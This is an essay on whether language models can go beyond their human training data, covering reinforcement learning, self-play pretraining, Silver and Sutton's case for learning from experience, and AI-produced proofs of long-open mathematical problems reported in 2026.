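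Difficulty matters for a similar reason. If the base model can already solve nearly every problem in a test within 64 tries, as with the 29 problems from GSM8K, there are almost no new problems left for the trained model to solve. Similarly, training Shen and colleagues' chess models mostly raised the probability of already likely moves on easy puzzles, but sometimes raised the probability of unlikely moves on hard ones.

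Sharpening each step can also expand the range of full solutions a model can reach. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model already gets each one right with probability 0.2. It would find the full solution about once in ten million tries. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the model would succeed 35 per cent of the time.

Reinforcement learning could not make this improvement on the ten-step problem alone. It needs easier problems that use the same skills, as in Prakash and Buvanesh's map experiment. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' training set, 60 per cent of the problems were at the easiest level. A training set of separate contest questions may offer much less opportunity to build one skill on another.

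Such combinations also take time to appear. In Du and colleagues' measurements, the format changed first, mostly within 50 steps, and reasoning improved later. In the letter-string task, combined steps became common only after thousands of rounds. *Ring-Zero* reports nearly the opposite order, with an early phase of discovery followed by a long phase of sharpening. The two accounts may describe different things, since a trillion-parameter model has many more unused methods to uncover at the start.

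In the released models that researchers have examined, sharpening explains most of the improvement on maths. The evidence for expansion is strongest when training is long and the problems build on one another. Apart from *Ring-Zero*, these studies used models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about the largest systems.

### The share of training spent on reinforcement learning

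The largest systems also get far more reinforcement learning than most of the models in these studies. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. DeepSeek reported that pretraining the base model took about 2.66 million chip-hours on the same hardware, so reinforcement learning added about 4 per cent to the chip time. It probably added a smaller percentage to the arithmetic performed, because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train on it.

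The share rose quickly at some companies. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, which would make it about half of the total. Leading developers rarely publish the split, so outsiders can't say what share is usual in 2026.

Pretraining remains important even when reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute, because each stage makes the other more valuable. Shen and colleagues found that models pretrained on more chess games gained more from each increase in reinforcement learning. But imitation now accounts for a smaller part of the training compute of some leading models than it did when DeepSeek-R1-Zero appeared.

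## Training without human data

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go were all it needed to practice. Language models have so far relied on human writing, which is in limited supply.

### The supply of human text

In Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

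A rough calculation gives a similar date. The stock is 20 times as large as the text used to train Llama 3 in 2024. If training computation grows fivefold a year and developers divide the increase evenly between larger models and more text, the amount of text grows about 2.2-fold a year and reaches 20 times the 2024 level in under four years.

Models could write more text, but training on it carelessly can make them worse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, cites a 2024 study by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. The study found that models deteriorate when each generation learns from the previous one's output, an effect called model collapse. Rare phrases and other rare items disappear first. If a model produces a phrase on average once in every 1,000 items, a sample of 1,000 items has a 37 per cent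 chance of not containing it. A model trained only on that sample may never produce the phrase, and then no later generation can learn it.

The result depends on discarding the old data. Suppose each generation estimates a population's average height from 1,000 heights drawn around the previous generation's estimate. If each new sample replaces the last, the expected squared error after ten generations is ten times that of the first. If each generation instead adds its sample to all the earlier ones, the error after ten generations is 1.55 times that of the first, and it stays below 1.65 times however many generations follow. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also cited in *From AGI to ASI*, found the same contrast in language models.

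A developer can also have a model make many attempts, select the best and train the next model on those, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. Genewein and colleagues therefore think a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it.

Some methods also get more out of existing text. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* describes a model that learns how documents relate to one another and then writes new ones. Training on these documents gave up to 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

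Human text is also getting harder to identify. Pew Research Center cites a 2026 study, based on the Internet Archive, that estimated AI's share of newly published web material at 35 per cent.

### Two networks that start from nothing

All of these methods begin with human writing. *Absolute Zero* did away with human-written problems but still needed a pretrained model. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed the pretrained model as well. They started with two small transformers with random parameters, a generator that writes programs and a learner that predicts what the programs output. Each round of training has four steps:

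1. The generator writes a batch of programs in a very simple language. Its basic instructions move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, repeat a section, read a random number, or output the current cell.
2. A computer runs each program, which produces a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). Any string of instructions will run, so even a random generator produces something.
3. The learner predicts each byte from the ones before it, and gradient descent adjusts it with the same penalty as in ordinary pretraining.
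4. Reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write programs that were useful to the learner.

For example, the program `+[.++]` sets a cell to 1 and then repeatedly outputs the cell and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

The hard part is deciding which programs were useful. The researchers first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by emitting random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They settled on a reward that increases with how strongly a program's output would push the learner's parameters and how closely that push matches the direction the parameters have moved over the second half of training so far. This gives little reward to output the learner has already mastered, which produces almost no push, or to random output, which pushes in no consistent direction.

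The loop also borrows from evolutionary algorithms. Some of the programs in each round are earlier successes with one instruction changed, added or deleted.

### What the learner could predict

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner, without further training, on real-world data encoded as bytes. The table gives the penalty in bits per byte (lower is better) for models with a million parameters. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 byte values scores 8.

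| Test data | Trained on random programs | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| Computer code in C | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| Recorded audio | 3.93 | 2.27 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Nobody can predict random bytes, so the last row is a check that the test works. The two columns used the same programming language, so the large differences between them come from the generator's search for useful programs. During self-play, the generator produced the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, within 512 rounds. The researchers did not find it in 164 million randomly written programs.

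Bloem (2025) showed in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* that training a model on random computation before it sees any real data can help. Random computation also helped in the new experiments, but the model improved much more slowly with added computation than it did with self-play.

A third set of models learned from random grammars, which are rules for building nested sequences of symbols. These models predicted text and code better than the self-play models, but were much worse on images, music and speech. Building in prior knowledge that language has nested structure can therefore produce a better model of language than self-play does.

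As computation increased, the self-play models improved along a power law,

L(C) = E + A × C^−α

where L is the penalty, C the computation, and E a floor that no amount of computation gets below. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about 25 per cent of the distance to the floor. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. This compares only the rates of improvement. The floor for self-play can be far higher, so a model can approach it quickly and still predict text badly.

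The learner also learned to do some in-context learning. Given enough examples in the prompt, it could reverse a string or look up a value in a list of pairs almost perfectly. When the task was to add two numbers, it first copied earlier numbers, then made less confident predictions as copying failed, and added correctly after about eight examples.

### The gap on text

A penalty of 5.34 bits per byte is high for text, equivalent to choosing each character from about 40 equally likely ones. Predicting from English character frequencies alone would give a penalty of roughly 4.5 bits.

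For comparison with ordinary pretraining, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained models of many sizes to predict human text byte by byte and fitted a formula to the results. For a model with 24 million parameters trained on 34 billion bytes, the formula gives about 1.2 bits per byte, equivalent to a choice among 2.3 equally likely characters. The largest self-play models were about that size, and their longest runs used the same number of bytes. For a model with a million parameters, the formula gives about 1.8 bits, although that size is well outside the range of the data. The comparison is approximate because the test texts also differed, but different texts can't explain a gap of 3.5 bits.

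Larger self-play models predict text better than the one in the table, but Cowsik and colleagues tested none above 25 million parameters, which is less than a thousandth of the size of many models in use.

People also contributed more than the title suggests. As with AlphaGo Zero, the system had no human examples, but people designed much of it. The researchers used web text and DNA sequences to choose settings such as the learning rate, although the networks never trained on either. They tried several rewards before choosing one, and they added ten shortcut instructions to the language for operations common in programs written by people.

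### Structure and facts

To explain why programs should help with text at all, the researchers divide what a model learns into two parts. Universal structure is found in many kinds of data, and includes repetition, nesting and rules that apply to their own results. Contingent information is specific to one world, such as the spelling of "yacht" or the winner of the 1966 World Cup. Their formula for the penalty has a separate term for each:

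L = E + A / N^α + B / D_c^β + C / D_u^γ

Here N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information it has learned from, D_u is the amount of universal structure, and A, B and C are constants. Self-play can increase D_u without limit, but it never changes D_c, so the third term stays fixed and the model has a higher floor.

The researchers tentatively suggest that much of the benefit of ordinary pretraining may come from universal structure, because their models improved at similar rates with nothing else to learn. The gap on text is evidence against this, at least for a model of this size. Most of the difference between 5.34 and 1.8 must come from knowledge of English or from structure that the small model had not yet found, and the experiment doesn't show how much comes from each.

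The split does suggest that self-play could be useful alongside human data. In another experiment, the researchers took a self-play model with 24.4 million parameters and trained it further on text, images or audio. It reached a low penalty sooner than a model that started with random parameters, after 320 million tokens instead of 496 million for audio, and 421 million instead of 588 million for images. The advantage had shrunk by the end of training, and these figures don't include the computation used for self-play.

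### The case for learning from experience

A model can learn about the world by acting in it, but not from a program's output. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems will come to learn mostly from such experience. They write that imitating people can produce competence at many things but is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in the most important ones, because new theorems and technologies are not in existing human data. They also think that a system that keeps improving will soon exhaust any fixed source of data, while experience keeps supplying new data because a stronger system gets into new situations.

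Their second argument is about where rewards should come from. People usually rate a model's advice before anyone has followed it, so the model can never discover a strategy that raters underestimate. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. A health assistant's reward might depend on a user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a materials-design system's reward might depend on the measured strength of the materials. People can still give feedback, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good after they have eaten it.

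They also ask how a system trained on human thought 5,000 years ago would have explained physical events. It might have invoked spirits, while one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People got past each of these stages by testing their ideas against the world. Genewein and colleagues similarly doubt that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could work out general relativity. Both thought experiments would be hard to run, because far too little text survives from before Newton to train a large model.

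Sutton himself went further in a 2025 interview with Patel, arguing that a language model has no goal, because predicting the next word changes nothing in the world. He also argued that it gets no feedback, because it learns what a person would say and not what would happen. Without a goal, no action is better than another. In the restaurant example, the model learns to copy the writer's figure whether or not the figure is right. In a talk reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton predicted that people would eventually see language models as a "momentary fixation of the world".

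This objection is strong against imitation alone but much weaker against imitation followed by reinforcement learning, where a program checks the model's answer and the model has something to achieve. Silver and Sutton's joint essay also leaves room for human data. They write that a small amount of human data may enable a large amount of learning without it. The essay's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that began with about 100,000 formal proofs created by people and then generated 100 million more.

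### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men have since started companies to pursue the idea. Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe. Three of the six people who joined as cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which performed very badly when trained without human games.

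Public reports up to September 2026 are about the company's money, computers and staff. In June, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the company as having no product.

Sutton's company, Oak Lab, shares its name with OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), a design that Sutton presented in 2025. An OaK system would set itself smaller problems, learn a way of acting to solve each one (an option), learn what each option leads to, and use that knowledge to plan. It would never stop learning. OaK is more a research plan than a working system. Sutton acknowledged that it needs neural networks that can keep learning for years without losing what they know, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably.

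Neither company is known to have published a result that tests the argument. The best evidence for it is still what AlphaGo Zero and its successors did in games.

### The difficulty of starting from nothing

A system with no human data has a severe cold start problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token messages. A health assistant that began with random parameters would have to produce a sensible one by chance before it could affect anyone's sleep. Silver and Sutton list dozens of things in the world that could serve as rewards, from exam results to energy consumption, but these don't help a system that can't yet influence them.

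Some researchers hope that older ideas from reinforcement learning will help train systems without human data, such as rewarding a system for exploring what it doesn't yet understand or having it learn a model of the world, as DreamerV3 did. Self-play pretraining may also help, because it gave random networks a steady signal from the first round and left them able to learn simple rules from examples, though none of these methods teaches a system what words mean.

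The essay's proposal for rewards seems to need that knowledge. A user would state a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The network has to interpret the request, and the obvious way to make it able to is to train it on human language. The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects more broadly that Silver and Sutton leave out one of the main ways people learn, which is from one another through language. For example, a child can be told which berries are poisonous instead of finding out by getting ill.

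Trials in the real world are also slow. If each trial of a health assistant took one night's sleep, a single user would need 13,000 years to match the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. With 100,000 users it would take seven weeks, so a company with many customers could manage it. But having more customers wouldn't shorten a trial whose outcome takes ten years to appear, and few people would volunteer while the assistant was still giving random advice. Silver and Sutton accept that the speed of physical experiments limits how fast such systems can improve, and suggest this limit may make them safer.

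### Starting with human data and moving on

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by imitating people first. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) tested a simple version. The system starts from expert demonstrations, tries other actions in the same situations, and learns from what happens next. In a simulated online shop, it did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than plain imitation did with all of them. In a simulated household, it needed half of them to do better. The experiment still used some demonstrations throughout.

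The leading developers are also moving toward relying less on human data. Genewein and colleagues write that the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. Human text could therefore become a small part of training without disappearing entirely.

Sutton would object that a system may stay confined to the human ideas it starts from. The Go experiments don't settle this, because none of them compared two programs that differed only in whether they learned from human games before practising.

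### What would decide it

The missing experiment would compare two systems with the same design and the same total computation, one that imitates people first and then learns from experience, and one that learns from experience throughout. The tasks would have to be less tidy than a board game, such as running a real computer network or finding stronger materials, and scored by results rather than by human raters. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several computation budgets, because how each system's performance changes with computation matters more than any single result.

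If the system without human data started far behind the imitator but improved faster and overtook it at a feasible budget, Sutton would be right that human data holds a system back. The evidence would be stronger still if the imitator levelled off near human ability while the other system kept improving. If the imitator stayed ahead at every budget, or the other system never began to improve, human data would be worth keeping for as long as it is available.

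Even a smaller test of self-play pretraining would be informative. Researchers could take a model that has learned all it can from a fixed collection of human text, add self-play, and measure how much more human text would have produced the same improvement. Cowsik and colleagues used self-play before training on text, so their results show that self-play can speed up learning from text, but not whether it can keep improving a model once the text runs out.

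## Results that exceed the human record

In autumn 2026, AI systems that had started out by imitating human text proved theorems that no person had managed to prove. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's worry that such systems stay confined to human ideas, but people posed every problem and developed much of the surrounding theory. In many cases experts had also guessed the correct answer but had not been able to prove it.

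In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) surveys the results that OpenAI released on 6 October and notes which answers surprised people in his field, theoretical computer science. The table adds a few results from other months.

| Question | What experts expected | What AI proved |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Riemann Hypothesis true? | Yes | Yes |
| Does randomness help a computer that has very little memory? | No | No |
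| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | They disagreed | Yes |
| What is the exponent of matrix multiplication? | Many expected 2 | 9/4 |
| Can a quantum computer perform any operation quickly, given the right classical data to look up? | Mostly no | Yes |
| Does Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points exactly one unit apart hold? | Erdős thought so | No |

A model that imitated expert opinion would have got the first two rows right without being able to prove either. It would probably have got the last three wrong, and a majority vote among experts would only have made the wrong answers more certain.

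### Proofs of what people already believed

The Riemann Hypothesis is about a function whose zeros, the inputs that make it equal 0, govern how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that all the zeros lie on one line, apart from some that are well understood. Bernhard Riemann wrote in 1859 that this was very probable, and that he had given up looking for a proof after a few brief attempts. A generalized version extends the claim to a family of similar functions.

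Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The original hypothesis had been in the human record for 167 years without a proof. The new proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At 50 lines a page, it would fill about 350,000 pages, compared with 109 for Wiles's main paper on Fermat's Last Theorem, although formal proofs are far wordier than ordinary ones.

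Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large square table of numbers. The permanent is a sum of products of the table's entries, defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. Short sequences can compute the determinant.

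*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that both proofs show the number of steps growing faster than any polynomial in the number of rows, n. Anthropic's lower bound is exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Because the bounds differ, the companies' models probably did not take the proof from a common source.

### A construction nobody had used

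Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is about problems in which many constraints have to hold at once. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that such a problem can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation would be enough. One consequence of the conjecture is that, for many practical optimization problems, a standard approximation is about as good as any fast method can achieve.

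Dana Moshkovitz, who had tried for years to prove the conjecture, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to detect errors, and proofs in this area often depend on choosing a suitable one. Moshkovitz did not recognise the proof's code as either of the two that researchers usually try. She still suspected that a proof might exist using a third, more natural code.

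Few people knew the previous attempts better than she did, so her reaction is good evidence that the key component was missing from the human record. The rest of the proof relies heavily on earlier human work. People were also making progress. When rumours of the AI proof spread in September, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result.

New results can also come from connecting things that separate groups of people already know. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the counterexample uses ideas from a distant field and that mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. Connecting fields in this way looks like a much harder version of what Abreu and colleagues tested with films and awards, where no single source had both of the facts needed.

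### An answer that most experts had wrong

Multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers) with n rows takes about n³ multiplications by the method taught in schools. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach as the matrices grow. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that Strassen lowered the upper bound on this exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and that researchers had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

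For matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant factors, the powers compare like this:

| Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|
| 3 (school method) | 10^18 |
| 2.371 (best by 2024) | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| 9/4 (true value) | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| 2 (expected value) | 10^12 |

OpenAI's models proved the two halves of the result separately. In early October the company released a method that reaches 9/4. It draws on a theory of Strassen's about the computational complexity of multiplication problems, but takes a completely different approach from the methods behind 2.371. Soon Rafael Pass gave an independent proof, and three other researchers extended the result to every number system in which division works. Those three also showed that this type of argument can never get below 9/4. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had written up the method for human readers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication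 in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

In November, OpenAI released a proof that no other argument can do better either. The proof assumes that some method beats 9/4. Such a method could be used repeatedly to shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, and enough rounds of shrinking would take them below it, which is impossible. Human researchers had proved only much weaker lower bounds, which showed that the number of multiplications must be at least a constant times n². Those bounds are consistent with an exponent of 2.

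A model that had perfectly learned to imitate the expert consensus would have confidently given the wrong number. The models' training data must have contained that consensus many times, so they had to give more weight to an argument than to what people usually write.

### How much came from uncredited people

Yang–Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down in 1954, underlies physicists' account of the forces inside atomic nuclei. Physicists have long calculated with its quantum version, but nobody had proved that the equations define a consistent theory in four-dimensional spacetime. OpenAI proved this for the pure theory, which leaves out matter. The Millennium Prize problem also requires a proof of a "mass gap", a minimum energy for the theory's particles, which was still open in late November.

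A committee of five physicists and mathematicians examined the proof and accepted it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, add that the earlier work the construction builds on "is not properly credited". Readers therefore cannot tell from the paper alone how much of the construction is new. A model may use an idea it learned in pretraining without any record of where the idea came from.

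The proof about the Navier–Stokes equations raises a harder version of the same question. The equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, a point where the mathematics fails, in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes a dispute over OpenAI's solution. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked with Alpöge on related problems for almost a year, with help from Claude and from OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its own attempt in September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on the drafts he had put into Codex.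 He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer his question about training. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies any ties to the other research.

Even if the model never saw the drafts, the rumour was useful, because people have a much better reason to put a lot of resources into a problem when they know it has just been solved.

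### How OpenAI ran its models

OpenAI has not described how it trained the internal model behind these results, but its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that those in the October release took, on average, computation equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

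The Navier–Stokes proof took far more work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that it took 10,000 agents 88 hours. If all the agents ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work by one agent. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

Failures also outnumbered the successes. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. If each group settles one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* covers an earlier set of ten results and quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems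 without success.

### Physics calculations and ordinary office work

Success was much more consistent on problems that an expert could already solve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 well-defined calculations from theoretical physics research. The problems were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers, and a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors.

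In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand. No model met the standard the institute expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

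A model that can invent a new code for the Unique Games proof can evidently have new ideas, so something about the office tasks must make new ideas harder to use or less rewarding to look for.

### Whether automatic checking explains the difference

One explanation is that a computer can check a proof but not a research report. A checker provides a verifiable reward during training, shows which attempts have failed while a model is working, and helps the company decide which results to publish.

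The Unique Games paper is an unusually good test because the same model produced both the proof, which comes with a Lean certificate, and the explanation, which no program scores. Moshkovitz called the explanation impossible to read without help from AI and found many of the citations irrelevant. The missing credit in the Yang–Mills paper fits the same pattern. Imitation alone had not made the model reliable at writing for readers or crediting others, even though these are ordinary skills with millions of human examples to copy.

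In Epoch AI's test, the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so they could not replace the missing checker. Writing more drafts does little for a model that can't tell which one is best.

Other evidence fits less well. GPT-6 Astra had no answer key when it did the physics calculations, so a model can be reliable without a checker at hand, perhaps because of habits it learned on checkable problems. Where the human solution was wrong, an automatic comparison with it would have marked the better answer as a mistake. Many of the October proofs also lacked a formal check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with Lean code, and that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the others because of a sign error. Three withdrawals among the roughly 400 papers without Lean code is a low rate, although errors in mathematics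 can go unnoticed for a long time.

Checkable problems also tend to be completely stated, which may matter as much as the check itself. The exponent of matrix multiplication can be defined in a few lines, whereas an Epoch AI employee knows from experience what a report is for, who will read it and which findings would surprise them. Much of that knowledge is tacit, and a short written task leaves it out. In the Yang–Mills proof, the statement itself was in doubt, because OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Lean could confirm the proof but not that the theorem was the one announced, so Douglas and colleagues had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed.

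Some of the contrast arises because the headlines in mathematics were about the successful 9 per cent, while Epoch AI counted every task it set. But a real difference remains, because experts had failed for decades to solve some of the 4,000 problems, while Epoch AI's staff do the tasks it set as part of their jobs.

Achievements outside mathematics mostly fit the explanation too. Genewein and colleagues mention a model that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and one that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. A computer can test both kinds of work by running the code. They also list AI systems that propose new uses for existing drugs, but testing those proposals takes slow experiments on cells or patients.

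### What the proofs cannot separate

All these systems combined pretraining, reinforcement learning and heavy computation at run time, and no developer has published results with one of the three removed. DeepMind made such a comparison for AlphaStar, showing how much the human games contributed. Epoch AI complains that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results, including how much computation they used. OpenAI's October release partly addressed this with computation estimates and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but it did not cover training.

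Without that comparison, the proofs can't settle the dispute over sharpening and expansion. Suppose a base model would write a particular proof once in 10,000 attempts. A single agent would almost certainly miss it, but 10,000 independent agents would have a 63 per cent chance of finding it, even if the model hadn't improved. The October results are harder to explain this way, since most came from one agent. The trained model must already have had fairly good coverage of those problems, but it is unknown whether this came from human text or from reinforcement learning.

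Nor do the proofs show that human text was necessary, because nobody has built a comparable system without it.

### Models trained on text from the past

A more controlled test of whether a model can go beyond its sources is to train it only on text from before a certain year and ask it for discoveries made later. Researchers then know what the training data contained and can check the model's answers against the actual discoveries.

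Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) did this for materials science in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. They trained a simple program on the abstracts of about 3.3 million scientific papers. It represents each word as a list of 200 numbers, and words that appear near similar words get similar numbers. Thermoelectric materials turn differences in temperature into electricity. The researchers looked for materials that no abstract had linked to the word "thermoelectric" but whose numbers were close to that word's numbers.

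To test the method, they repeated the training several times, each time using only abstracts published before a chosen past year. The 50 highest-ranked materials were on average eight times as likely as a randomly chosen material to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years. One of the best thermoelectrics, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, would have ranked in the top five about four years before anyone reported its thermoelectric properties.

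The record therefore contained useful hints that nobody had put together. However, the score counted what scientists later studied, and those scientists had read the same papers. The program may partly have predicted what researchers would study next, which is closer to imitating them than to outdoing them.

Language models can attempt tasks beyond ranking. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on about 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested it on computer programming, which did not exist before 1931, by showing it some short Python programs and asking it to write others. It solved only a few very simple problems, mostly by making small changes to the examples. For instance, given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.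 This was a correct inference about something absent from its training text, but the prompt had supplied nearly all of it.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested a far more ambitious version: train a model on what people knew in 1911 and test whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be remarkable, but much of what Einstein needed was already in print. Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. The model would still have to combine these and find the right equations.

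Failure would be difficult to interpret, because the text used for talkie is less than a fiftieth of what Llama 3 was trained on, and a model trained on so little may lack the general ability to do physics. Modern text can also leak into old collections, because a scanned book can have the wrong date or a modern introduction. Researchers could make up for some of the missing text with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems from before the cut-off, which would also let them compare the same model with and without that training.
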